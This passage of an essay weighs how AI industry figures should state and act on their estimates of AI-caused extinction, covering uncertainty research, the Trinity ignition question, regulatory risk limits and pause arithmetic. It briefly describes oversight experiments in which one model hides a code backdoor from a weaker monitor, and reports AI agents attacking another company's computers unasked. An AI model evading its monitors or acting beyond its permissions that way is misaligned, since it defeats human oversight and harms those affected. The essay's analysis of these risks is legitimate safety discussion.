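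Evan Hubinger's reply was better than a bare number because he gave an outcome and a deadline, but he didn't say which systems worried him. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was thinking of future AI that repeatedly improves itself. Maxwell (2026) mentioned that current risks were low, but the headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, left this out and changed "more than 10%" to "10%". Most people who hear the number may never hear a qualification that comes later, or even one sentence away.

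### The case against numbers

Some engineers thought Hubinger should have given no number. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) objected that a probability implies both expertise and evidence. When Anthropic's head of alignment science says 10%, most people assume they are hearing an expert estimate, but no field has a track record of predicting extinction from AI, and Gold points out that Hubinger finished college in 2019. As for evidence, epidemiologists could compare earlier outbreaks and study infected populations during the Covid pandemic, whereas estimates of extinction from AI come mostly from prior beliefs and judgement. Gold wants people at AI companies to explain how things could go wrong and warn the public "without making up numbers".

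Gold is right that listeners can mistake a credence for a measurement. His point about Hubinger's age is weaker, because Geoffrey Hinton has worked on AI for decades and gives a similar figure. A better version of the objection is that nobody is an expert on everything such an estimate covers. Benthall notes that if AI kills us by helping someone design a virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and whether anyone could make one that deadly is a question for other sciences. A speaker who says how he fears AI could kill us lets specialists such as virologists check that part of his reasoning. He also gives the public something to ask for, such as better defences against pandemics, that would be worth having even if he is wrong about AI.

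Removing the number creates another problem, because the words that replace it are vague. Gold himself says that AI "poses serious risks", which could describe a 0.1% chance of extinction or a 40% one. He also accepts that subjective probabilities are useful for comparing and updating beliefs, and the public can use them in the same way. If Hubinger says 10% this year and 30% next year, people will learn that something has alarmed him, even if both figures are rough. They wouldn't learn this if he called the risk serious both times.

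In *The contagion of fear*, Bryan Cantrill (2026) objects to spreading fear more than to how the probabilities are calculated. Cantrill, who builds computers, confesses that in his first year at university he and some friends ran into a computer lab full of students writing term papers and shouted that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed and yanked out cables, and some lost their work in the week before finals. When the pranksters admitted that they had made it up, some students didn't believe them. Cantrill concluded that the public has to trust experts, so experts who spread fear abuse that trust. He thinks claims of extinction are the most extraordinary a technologist can make and need equally extraordinary evidence.

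The comparison is unfair to Hubinger in one important way, because Cantrill knew there was no virus. A student who believed he had seen one would have been right to warn people, though he should also have said how sure he was and told them to save their work before pulling out the cables.

Cantrill is more persuasive on how fear spreads among experts. He suspects that Coxon caught his fears from somebody else, and warns that the number of frightened experts becomes "its own kind of evidence". If ten researchers all say 10% because they read the same few essays, a listener has heard something closer to one opinion than to ten. This is a good reason for a speaker to say where his estimate comes from and whether he worked it out himself. (Cantrill's own post shows how easily figures travel, since it attributes the 10% to Coxon as well as to Hubinger.)

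To show how ghoulish Hubinger's claim is, Cantrill restates it for parents as a greater than 10% chance that AI will kill their newborn before middle school. The restatement is fair, and if Hubinger believes what he wrote, those parents have a strong case for hearing it from him.

### What builders owe the people they endanger

The argument for disclosure doesn't require the number to be accurate. Suppose the head of safety at a drug company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new medicine will kill the people who take it, but can't fully explain why. Patients would want to know that before taking it, and they would want someone to investigate. They might decide that the estimate was wrong. But they couldn't respond to the estimate at all if the head of safety kept quiet until the evidence was extraordinary.

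Cantrill's standard of evidence is appropriate for someone who asks the public to accept that the risk really is 10%. But Hubinger wrote "I personally think", and was reporting what someone in his job believes, which is a fact about the company that the public has few other ways to learn. Stanciuc describes the post as "the person responsible for the work describing its state". Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan was probably more useful than his percentage, because he is in an excellent position to know whether it has one.

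Disclosing such information gives listeners a reason to look into the subject, though it can't make them reach the right answer. Gowers had avoided books about extinction from AI, much as he once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat. When he finally read about the subject, he found that his objections were the sort that come to mind first and already had standard replies. He is still very uncertain, and says he isn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular view.

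According to Fortune, politicians' response to Coxon and Hubinger was also immediate and bipartisan in a way that the response to four earlier warnings from insiders hadn't been, and within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Nobody can say how much of this was due to the number, because the two men posted so close together and after such an alarming summer.

If the public punishes researchers for stating their estimates, fewer will state them. Imagine two companies whose safety researchers all think the risk of extinction is 10%. A researcher at one of them says so, and strangers spend a week mocking him and accusing him of marketing. The other company says nothing, and journalists leave it alone. Staff at both will probably conclude that it is safer to keep quiet, and before long the public will hear about the danger only from people who have resigned. Amodei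 told CBS News that the industry had lied about the risks for too long, and it is hard to object to such lying while also objecting to employees who speak honestly.

None of this protects Hubinger from criticism of his work. Hugo's honesty about the crack doesn't mean the town has agreed to live under it. But critics who think Anthropic shouldn't be building this technology should object to the work itself, which would be just as dangerous if Hubinger had kept his estimate to himself.

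Disclosure can also do harm. A Tech Policy Press article about violence against the technology industry accepts that transparency about risk is healthy, but warns that fear of the end of the world can lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Some people already think violence follows logically from believing in the risk. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* reports that some readers refused to believe Coxon because anyone who thought such a thing would surely be bombing data centres. This danger is a good reason to be clear that catastrophe isn't certain and to tell frightened people what they can lawfully do, but a poor reason to keep the public ignorant of a risk to their lives.

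### How people react to an uncertain number

Gold worries that a number sounds more solid than it is, but a speaker who admits that his number is uncertain might lose his listeners' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

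In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. For unemployment, one group saw only the estimate of 1,484,000 people, a second also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The other two topics had equivalent versions. The table gives the average ratings across the three topics. Higher scores mean more perceived uncertainty or more trust, and the trust scores run from 1 to 7.

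| Version | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and words | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the numerical range, but it made no statistically significant difference to their trust in the number or the writers. Saying that the number could be "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust in both, perhaps because it was less informative. The range was only about 5% either side of the estimate, and a reader given only the words could reasonably have imagined a much wider one.

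The researchers also ran a test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website in October 2019. The site randomly showed each reader an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain than those who saw only the number, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much. Adding only the word "estimated" made no clear difference to how certain the figure seemed. An executive who says "roughly 20%" may therefore think he has admitted to guessing when most of his listeners haven't noticed.

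Migration is a more divisive subject. In an experiment on it with about a thousand people, those who disliked immigration trusted the official figure less to begin with, but their attitudes didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to discuss AI with people on both sides.

AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, from a group that studies the future of AI, concludes that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". For extinction, that goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The experiments used estimates of present or past facts, mostly from official sources, and readers could assume that somebody had counted something. A p(doom) is a forecast based on judgement, and an honest range might run from 5% to 40%. Every version in the experiments also included a number, so they can't show whether Hubinger should have given one. They do suggest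 that a speaker who gives a number should put a range beside it, and that he needn't fear for his credibility if he does. Leaving the range out may be riskier. In Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warns that when the media present rough estimates as absolutes, people may "end up feeling misled".

### Sober language and plain language

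A speaker can explain his estimate well and still choose the wrong tone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argued that people should avoid "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He thought that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He believed this made a backlash inevitable, so that by 2026 enthusiasm for AI was driving many political decisions even though the danger was much closer. He wanted people to discuss the risks in a "sober, fact-based" way that was likely to survive changes of fashion.

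He is surely right that a warning should outlast a news cycle, and that someone who predicts certain doom leaves people little reason to act. It is much less clear that alarming language caused the backlash. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the backlash came mainly from a coordinated effort by business interests, and from people treating each year of survival as proof that the fears were overblown. Neither man offers much evidence about the cause.

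Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei's restraint helps people look away. He would replace Amodei's "autonomy risks" with "AI takeover" or "everyone dies". "At some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying," he writes. In September, "kill all humans" got far more attention than years of careful essays had, which gave his view some support. But it is too early to know whether that attention will fade or turn into the kind of backlash Amodei described.

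The two men's advice is easier to combine than one might expect from their argument. "This could kill everyone, and I don't know how likely that is" is sober, and a child could understand it. Euphemism makes a statement less informative without making it calmer. Speakers who are frightened can say so, but people accused Clark of manipulation over his "appropriate fear", so it helps if the fear doesn't take up most of the speech.

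Insiders may not realise how strange they sound to the public. Axios observed that AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" that is foreign to most people, who increasingly hear the estimates as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. Among themselves, researchers can state a 10% chance of extinction and go back to work, because their colleagues already know the arguments for doing so. Outsiders don't know those arguments, so when a speaker doesn't explain why he is building something he fears, they guess at his motive, such as pushing up the share price. Goedecke thinks they guess wrongly, because people worried about AI have spent two decades spelling out what they believe and why. But most of that explaining took place on forums and in papers that the public never read. Anyone who speaks to the public should assume that listeners are hearing for the first time that AI might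 kill them.

### When is it all right to joke?

Doctors have thought harder than most people about joking in the presence of death. The bioethicist Katie Watson begins *Gallows Humor in Medicine* (2011) with a story a friend told her about his time as a young doctor. At three in the morning, he and two colleagues in an emergency room were wondering why their pizza was late when the boy delivering it came in with a gunshot wound. They worked on him for forty minutes, but he died. Afterward they found the pizza box outside, and one of them asked, "How much you think we ought to tip him?" They laughed and ate the pizza. Fifteen years later, her friend wanted to know if the joke had been wrong.

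Watson thought it hadn't. According to The Hastings Center's *Is Gallows Humor in Medicine Wrong?* (2011), she considered death the butt of the joke, not the boy. The joke harmed nobody, and it may have helped the doctors get through the shift and look after the next patient. Telling it in front of his family would have been unethical. She asks whether a joke abuses a patient, trust or power. She rejects the idea that "anything goes" because the work is hard, and says coping can then be used "as cover for cruelty".

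The World's *Medical humor can be OK* (2016), which discusses her article, notes that a joke from a surgeon in a television drama would sound very different coming from your own doctor, and recalls a patient whose phone accidentally recorded his doctors mocking him during a colonoscopy. MedHumChat's *Katie Watson* reproduces an online discussion of the article in which one clinician's rule is to "punch up or at yourself".

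In 2015 Sam Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies first. He chose his target fairly well. On the kindest reading, he was making fun of founders and investors who would happily get rich on the way to the apocalypse, a group he was about to join, rather than the people who would die.

Altman's joke is much harder to defend when we consider who was listening. The young doctors joked where the boy's family couldn't hear them, but everyone who hears a public joke about the end of the world is a potential victim. The doctors had also just spent forty minutes trying to save the boy, whereas Altman was helping to found a company to build the technology he was joking about, and other people would bear nearly all of the harm.

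So the joke was a bad one to make in public, but a single joke is weak evidence that Altman didn't care. Watson's test gives much less reason to criticise an alignment researcher who says something equally dark to a colleague after a failed experiment, because he has been trying to prevent the disaster and his colleague knows that. He loses most of that defence if he posts the remark on X.

### Rewriting "20%"

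Suppose the head of a frontier company is on stage, and an interviewer asks for his p(doom). He says "20%", and the interviewer moves on. To turn this into something a listener could use, he first has to work out what he means. He decides that he is thinking of the period up to 2040, and that about half of the 20% is extinction and the other half a permanent loss of control that most people survive. He also thinks there is a two-thirds chance that somebody builds superintelligence by then, and he sees little danger if nobody does. His chance of catastrophe if somebody succeeds must therefore be

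0.20 ÷ (2/3) = 0.30.

He might then say:

> I think there's about a 20% chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2040 that humanity never recovers from. About half of that is the chance that everyone dies, and the rest is the chance that people survive but lose control of their future for good. If we or our competitors succeed in building superintelligence by then, I'd put the chance at 30%. I'm frightened of future models, not the ones you can use today. Nobody can calculate this from past cases, because there aren't any. It's my judgement, and most of the people I've discussed it with work in this industry. You could talk me down to 5% or up to 40%. I'm worried mostly because our models still break rules we trained them to follow, and we don't have a method I'd trust for controlling a much smarter one. I'm still building it because I think our competitors would be less careful. I may be wrong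 about that, and I'd lose a lot of money if we stopped. We won't train our next model until outside testers have published what they found in this one. I'd support a law that made every company do the same, and you can ask your representative whether she would.

This takes about a minute and a half to say. Gold would still dislike the number, but nobody could mistake it for a measurement. The promise about outside testers is probably the hardest part for the executive to say, because people could check whether he kept it.

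Most news reports will quote only one sentence, so he should also have a short version ready:

> I think there's something like a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2040, and that's my judgement, not a measurement.

The short version leaves out his reasons and his promise but includes what would happen, to whom and by when. A headline writer could make it sound like a scientific finding only by cutting the sentence in half.

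## What would it be fitting to do about one's own estimate?

An executive who has clearly explained why he estimates a 20% chance of extinction still has to decide whether to continue his work. That depends on how much risk anyone may take with other people's lives, and on what would happen if he stopped. The decision has little precedent, but a few physicists faced a similar one during the Second World War.

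### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released could heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, and the reaction might spread around the planet. The hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in a similar way.

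Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the work and was on holiday there. In his 1956 memoir, Compton wrote that they agreed never to make the bomb unless the theorists could show reliably that it wouldn't explode the air or the sea. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Hans Bethe, another theorist, soon found that Teller had underestimated how much heat the air would lose as radiation, and the project went on.

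A more famous version comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. By her account, he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. There is good reason to doubt this, since no wartime calculation with such a result seems to have survived, and a result just under the limit is suspiciously convenient. Bethe later wrote that Buck had misunderstood, and that ignition was impossible, "not a matter of probabilities". But Compton lived for three years after the article and apparently never corrected it, so he may have said something of the sort.

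Although Bethe was right that air either burns or doesn't, a physicist could still assign a probability to the calculation containing a mistake, and one who put it at three in a million would have been very confident in the calculation. In 1954 designers from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had overlooked how one isotope of lithium would react, and the fallout poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

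The fullest analysis of the atmosphere problem is Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, a year after the first test. Teller and two colleagues compared the energy that burning nitrogen would add to a patch of hot air with the energy the air would radiate away. Even on assumptions that favoured burning, the air would lose more energy than it gained, so the fire would go out. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

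On the evening before that first test, code-named Trinity, Enrico Fermi reportedly offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and if so whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was annoyed, though he wrote in his memoirs that he came to think Fermi had been trying to calm people's nerves. Fermi's offer was at least as flippant as Altman's joke about great companies. But the physicists had treated the danger as a reason to stop until they had an answer, and by the time Fermi joked about it they believed the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

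Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% is accepting a risk about 33,000 times the limit Buck attributed to Compton. Even if she invented the limit, the conduct Compton described in his memoir is a demanding standard, because he was prepared to give up the bomb while he thought Germany might be building one.

### The Compton constant

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to build AI more capable than people ends with humanity losing control of the Earth. He told the *Guardian* that it wasn't enough for the companies to say they felt good about it.

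Tegmark and three students had tried to estimate the Compton constant themselves. They examined a popular plan in which people use an AI model they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. To test how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one, they had models play games against each other, such as one in which a model hides a backdoor in computer code and another tries to find it. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger on a scale like chess ratings, a gap at which the stronger player should win about ten times as often as the weaker. Their estimates were about 52% for a debating game and about 10% for the backdoor game. They concluded that the Compton constant was probably above 90%.

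Such a calculation is much less solid than the work on the atmosphere. Teller knew roughly how nitrogen behaves, but nobody knows how far ahead of its overseer a superintelligence would be, or whether a game about backdoors resembles a real escape. A calculated 90% may be no more reliable than Hubinger's "more than 10%". The calculation would still be useful, because a company that had to publish it would have to reveal its assumptions, which outsiders could then criticize.

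### What a safety regulator accepts

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates hazardous industries, set out a more ordinary benchmark in 2001. Its guidance suggests that an industry should not expose a member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. Companies below that limit must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, until it is about 1 in a million a year.

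If a person gives 10% to extinction within ten years and spreads the risk evenly, the annual risk is

1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1%, which is roughly a hundred times the British limit.

That comparison is generous to AI, because the limit applies to the risk of one person dying, whereas extinction would kill everyone. The regulator was stricter about accidents with many victims. It considered an accident that kills fifty people intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year, and it suggested no figure for one that kills eight billion.

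No regulator would license a chemical plant on these odds. AI builders can reply that closing a dangerous plant removes the danger, whereas closing one frontier company might leave nearly all the danger from AI in place.

### If someone else would build it anyway

On this view, a builder should consider how much the total risk changes if the company builds instead of abstaining. Amodei writes that Anthropic's founders thought a careful company could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker 2026), a post sponsored by an AI start-up, explains one way this could work. Safety measures take time and money, so a company needs a lead to implement them. If the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

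Suppose Ivy runs a frontier company and believes the following.

| What happens | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Ivy builds and the others race | 20% |
| Ivy abstains and the others race | 22% |
| All the companies slow down | 8% |

If Ivy can choose only between building and abstaining, she should build, because this lowers the risk by two percentage points, and

0.02 × 8,200,000,000 = 164 million expected deaths avoided.

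By her own sums, Ivy does more good by going to work than almost anyone in history. That ought to make her check them.

The two points are the difference between two guesses, either of which could easily be off by five points. Suppose the risk without Ivy's company is 19%, because its rivals would hurry less if they weren't chasing it. Then her company adds one percentage point, or 82 million expected deaths. Ivy couldn't learn from her daily work whether her company lowers the risk or raises it, and she gets rich only if she keeps believing that it lowers it. Her rivals can make the same argument, but if three company heads each think the other two are more careless, at most one of them can be right.

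An error of this kind is quite plausible, since Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. He hopes Anthropic can offset this through a "race to the top". For example, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but points out that Anthropic's example draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that its success has brought it political influence. But the post estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use for safety when it matters most.

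Ivy's figures are much clearer about a joint slowdown. It would lower the risk by 12 points, six times what her company achieves by building. Even a small increase in the chance of a slowdown is valuable. If she could make one just a single percentage point likelier, that would be worth

0.01 × 0.12 × 8,200,000,000 = 9.84 million expected lives.

She could be wrong by several points about every figure in the table and still have good reason to seek a joint slowdown. Nate Soares reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He isn't sure whether being safer than the competition can make it moral to build superintelligence, but he thinks anyone who tries takes on an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances".

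### Could stopping alone bring the others along?

In June 2026 Anthropic said it would favour a pause, but according to Fortune (2026) only if several well-funded labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* explains that the company thought a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. But the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead".

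Ivy can work out how likely the others must be to follow her before it is worth stopping alone. Suppose they will certainly go on racing while she does, but that if she stops publicly there is a chance q that they all slow down. Stopping lowers the risk if

8q + 22(1 − q) < 20,

which means that q must be more than 1/7, or about 14%. So she needn't think it likely that others will follow her, though she must think it a serious possibility.

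The threshold is lower if she can change her mind. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. Suppose a failed attempt costs Ivy some of her lead and raises the risk from 20% to 20.5%. Then the pause is worth trying if

8q + 20.5(1 − q) < 20,

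which requires only q > 4%. Irving concedes that conditional pauses have a difficulty of their own, because a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding.

Influence can also make building less risky than abstaining. If Ivy's company has a 15% chance of bringing about a slowdown while it is at the frontier, and only a 5% chance after it leaves, the risk is 18.2% if she builds and 21.3% if she abstains. But she would need to use that influence to press for a slowdown.

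Much of this was in dispute in November 2026, after the blogger Scott Alexander attacked a position he named SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the view that safety-minded companies must stop, and their worried employees must quit, whatever their competitors do. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is for everyone to pause, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to pause together. But he thinks a general pause probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, he wants careful companies to be in front.

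In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that people should prepare for a world without a pause. But he thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue, and that researchers who quit and raise the alarm make a pause more likely.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, finds Alexander's plan uncomfortably close to plain nationalism. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he argues that both come down to the good guys accelerating to get there before the bad guys. He argues against Alexander using one of Alexander's own old essays, which praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right. Racing doesn't favor those people, since people who are wrong about being the good guys can race just as fast. Ivy should give her estimate less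 weight because most of her competitors probably have one just like it, though this doesn't show that hers is false.

### Nobody asked the passengers

Even if Ivy's calculations are correct, she is making a decision that belongs partly to the other 8.2 billion people. Most of them have never heard of her, and they haven't agreed to a 20% risk.

She might answer that anyone would prefer 20% to 22%, so she can assume the public's consent. Surgeons reason like this when they operate on an unconscious patient. But the public can be asked, and it may reject Ivy's estimate or prefer the 8%. Suppose a very drunk man is about to drive a bus, and a slightly less drunk man takes the wheel instead. The passengers are a little safer, but they might have preferred that he keep the bus from leaving.

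There is also a moral difference between failing to prevent a danger and creating one. Some people think Ivy may not endanger everyone herself, even to stop someone else from endangering them slightly more. Others think the people at risk would care only about the total risk. Holding the second view doesn't excuse a builder from asking those people what they care about, because they are the ones who would know.

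Consent can't require everyone to agree, or nobody could build a power station. We usually settle for laws that voters can change. An AI developer can therefore partly answer the objection that people haven't consented to the risk by telling the public what he believes and supporting laws that would let them stop him. But most of the people at risk can't vote on American laws. The physicists who ran the Trinity nuclear test didn't ask for consent either, but they thought the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, which makes them easier to forgive than developers who think there's a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction.

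### Leaving, changing direction and joining

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work and he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." By calling it an excuse, he seemed to admit that it didn't console him completely. He was 75 and famous, so leaving was a smaller sacrifice for him than it would be for most people.

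Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 70%, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company wanted departing staff to promise not to criticise it. He refused, though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares, but he hadn't known that it would when he refused.

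When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Jacob Coxon left seven months later. Both men were worried enough to change what they did, but it is less certain that leaving lowered the risk. A safety researcher who quits may leave the company slightly more careless, and his warning has to do enough good to make up for that. Coxon's warning may have done so, since his employer publicly called for a slowdown four days later, though Amodei gave other reasons for the call.

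In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who was never at a frontier company, turned from making AI more capable to making it safe. He later chaired an international scientific report on AI risks, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in donations, to design AI that estimates probabilities honestly and has no goals of its own. This is probably the easiest kind of change to approve of, because he isn't adding much to the danger he fears. It is also easier to make for a celebrated professor whom donors will fund.

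Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who warned that people put off their fear of AI, left a philanthropic foundation in November 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the written constitution that describes it. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a "double-digit" probability that AI will destroy humanity's future. He thinks that no private company should be able to "impose this kind of risk on every living human", that nobody has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that its benefits don't currently justify the danger. He wants governments and companies to prevent anyone from building it until people understand far better how to do so safely.

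He stated the case against Anthropic about as well as a critic could, and he joined anyway. This is consistent if he expects Claude to exist with or without him and thinks its character affects how dangerous it will be. He also accepts that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally. But someone has to notice when that time comes, and a person's salary, friends and shares may make that harder.

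A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares when he might have to say that a model was unsafe. He replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would go a long way towards removing it. He planned to accept them for now, partly to donate money and partly for the freedom and security they would give him and his family. His unusual candour about the selfish reason lets other people allow for the conflict when they weigh his judgement, though it doesn't reduce the conflict itself.

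### Amodei calls for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes AI more capable. He said two things had convinced him: AI was now helping to build its successors, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

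He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much about deception from the weak models of the time. Slowing down to study them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from how today's models misbehave, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about research, but governments could also have spent three years writing laws.

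His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which was the only one it could take alone.

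Other leaders approved at once. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated that he considers advanced AI a greater risk than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering slowing down, and the company had just delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Musk's post committed him to nothing, while delaying a launch costs a company some revenue. But if the leaders had been racing only because the others were, this was a very good opportunity to stop together.

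Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, thinks Amodei means what he says but puts his commercial ambitions first. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that the proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". The share sale went ahead in November. Karpf's test is reasonable, because a company with public shareholders will find it harder to give up revenue, and because Altman had ruled out a 2026 share sale at the same time. Altman may have had other reasons for waiting. Anthropic can also say that it needs money for safety work, although the same money will pay for larger models.

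In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026), Olson calls for more than a delay. She argues that if Amodei truly agreed with Coxon, he would halt his most advanced research, above all on AI that can build its own successors. She thinks Anthropic could do very well by helping businesses use its existing models. As a precedent, she cites the voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments that leading biologists called for in 1974. Scientists largely observed it until they agreed on safety rules at a conference the next year. It helped that they were a fairly small group with little money at stake.

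Coxon's own suggestion is a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would impose by law the slowdown in the last row of Ivy's table. Its great advantage is that no company would have to trust its rivals or give up its place. An American ban wouldn't bind China, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a reason to negotiate with China and to keep the ban short enough to preserve some of America's lead, but not a reason for American companies to race one another.

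### The steps of November

On 30 November Amodei listed the steps Anthropic was taking on its own. He calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. Parekh's newsletter post about the essay, *AI* (2026), gives the fullest account of them.

| Step | Cost to Anthropic | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones | Two weeks of the model's help | Applies only to models that advance the frontier |
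| Delay pretraining of the next model from November to at least January | Six weeks or more of its lead | Covers one model |
| Move dozens of capability staff to safety and security, and over 100 more now | Skilled labour, including senior leads | The company can move them back |
| Pause general release of new frontier models until filters against misuse improve | Sales | The company can still use the models itself |
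| Restrict access to its most sensitive models and fix over 18,000 security flaws | Engineers' time | Guards trade secrets as well as the public |

The delay is probably the biggest sacrifice of these. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei explaining that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The delay is evidence that his estimate affects what he does, since a company that cared only about winning would have been unlikely to delay voluntarily.

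Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after the company raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. One day's trading can't show what the delay will cost shareholders, but it hasn't visibly cost them anything so far.

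Ortutay also reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose the company stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at the doubled pace for the remaining 46 weeks of a year. It would still get through

46 × 2 = 92 weeks

of progress at the old rate, instead of 52. In fact a delay to pretraining leaves much other work going on. So Anthropic is slowing down only compared with how fast it could now go.

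The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that AI needs six more generations to pass beyond human control. The waiting periods would then add

6 × 14 = 84 days,

or less than three months of life for everybody. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would add between 360 and 540 days. That is close to the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. At 14 days a time, it would take 26 generations to gain even one year. He does say that Anthropic's wait could grow, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports.

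Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei could reply that if Anthropic fell behind, someone else might cause the disaster at the same time. That is a serious argument against stopping for a year, but a much weaker one against waiting 30 days instead of 14. Amodei would need to explain why Anthropic would lose so much influence over such a small difference.

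### When does an estimate govern conduct?

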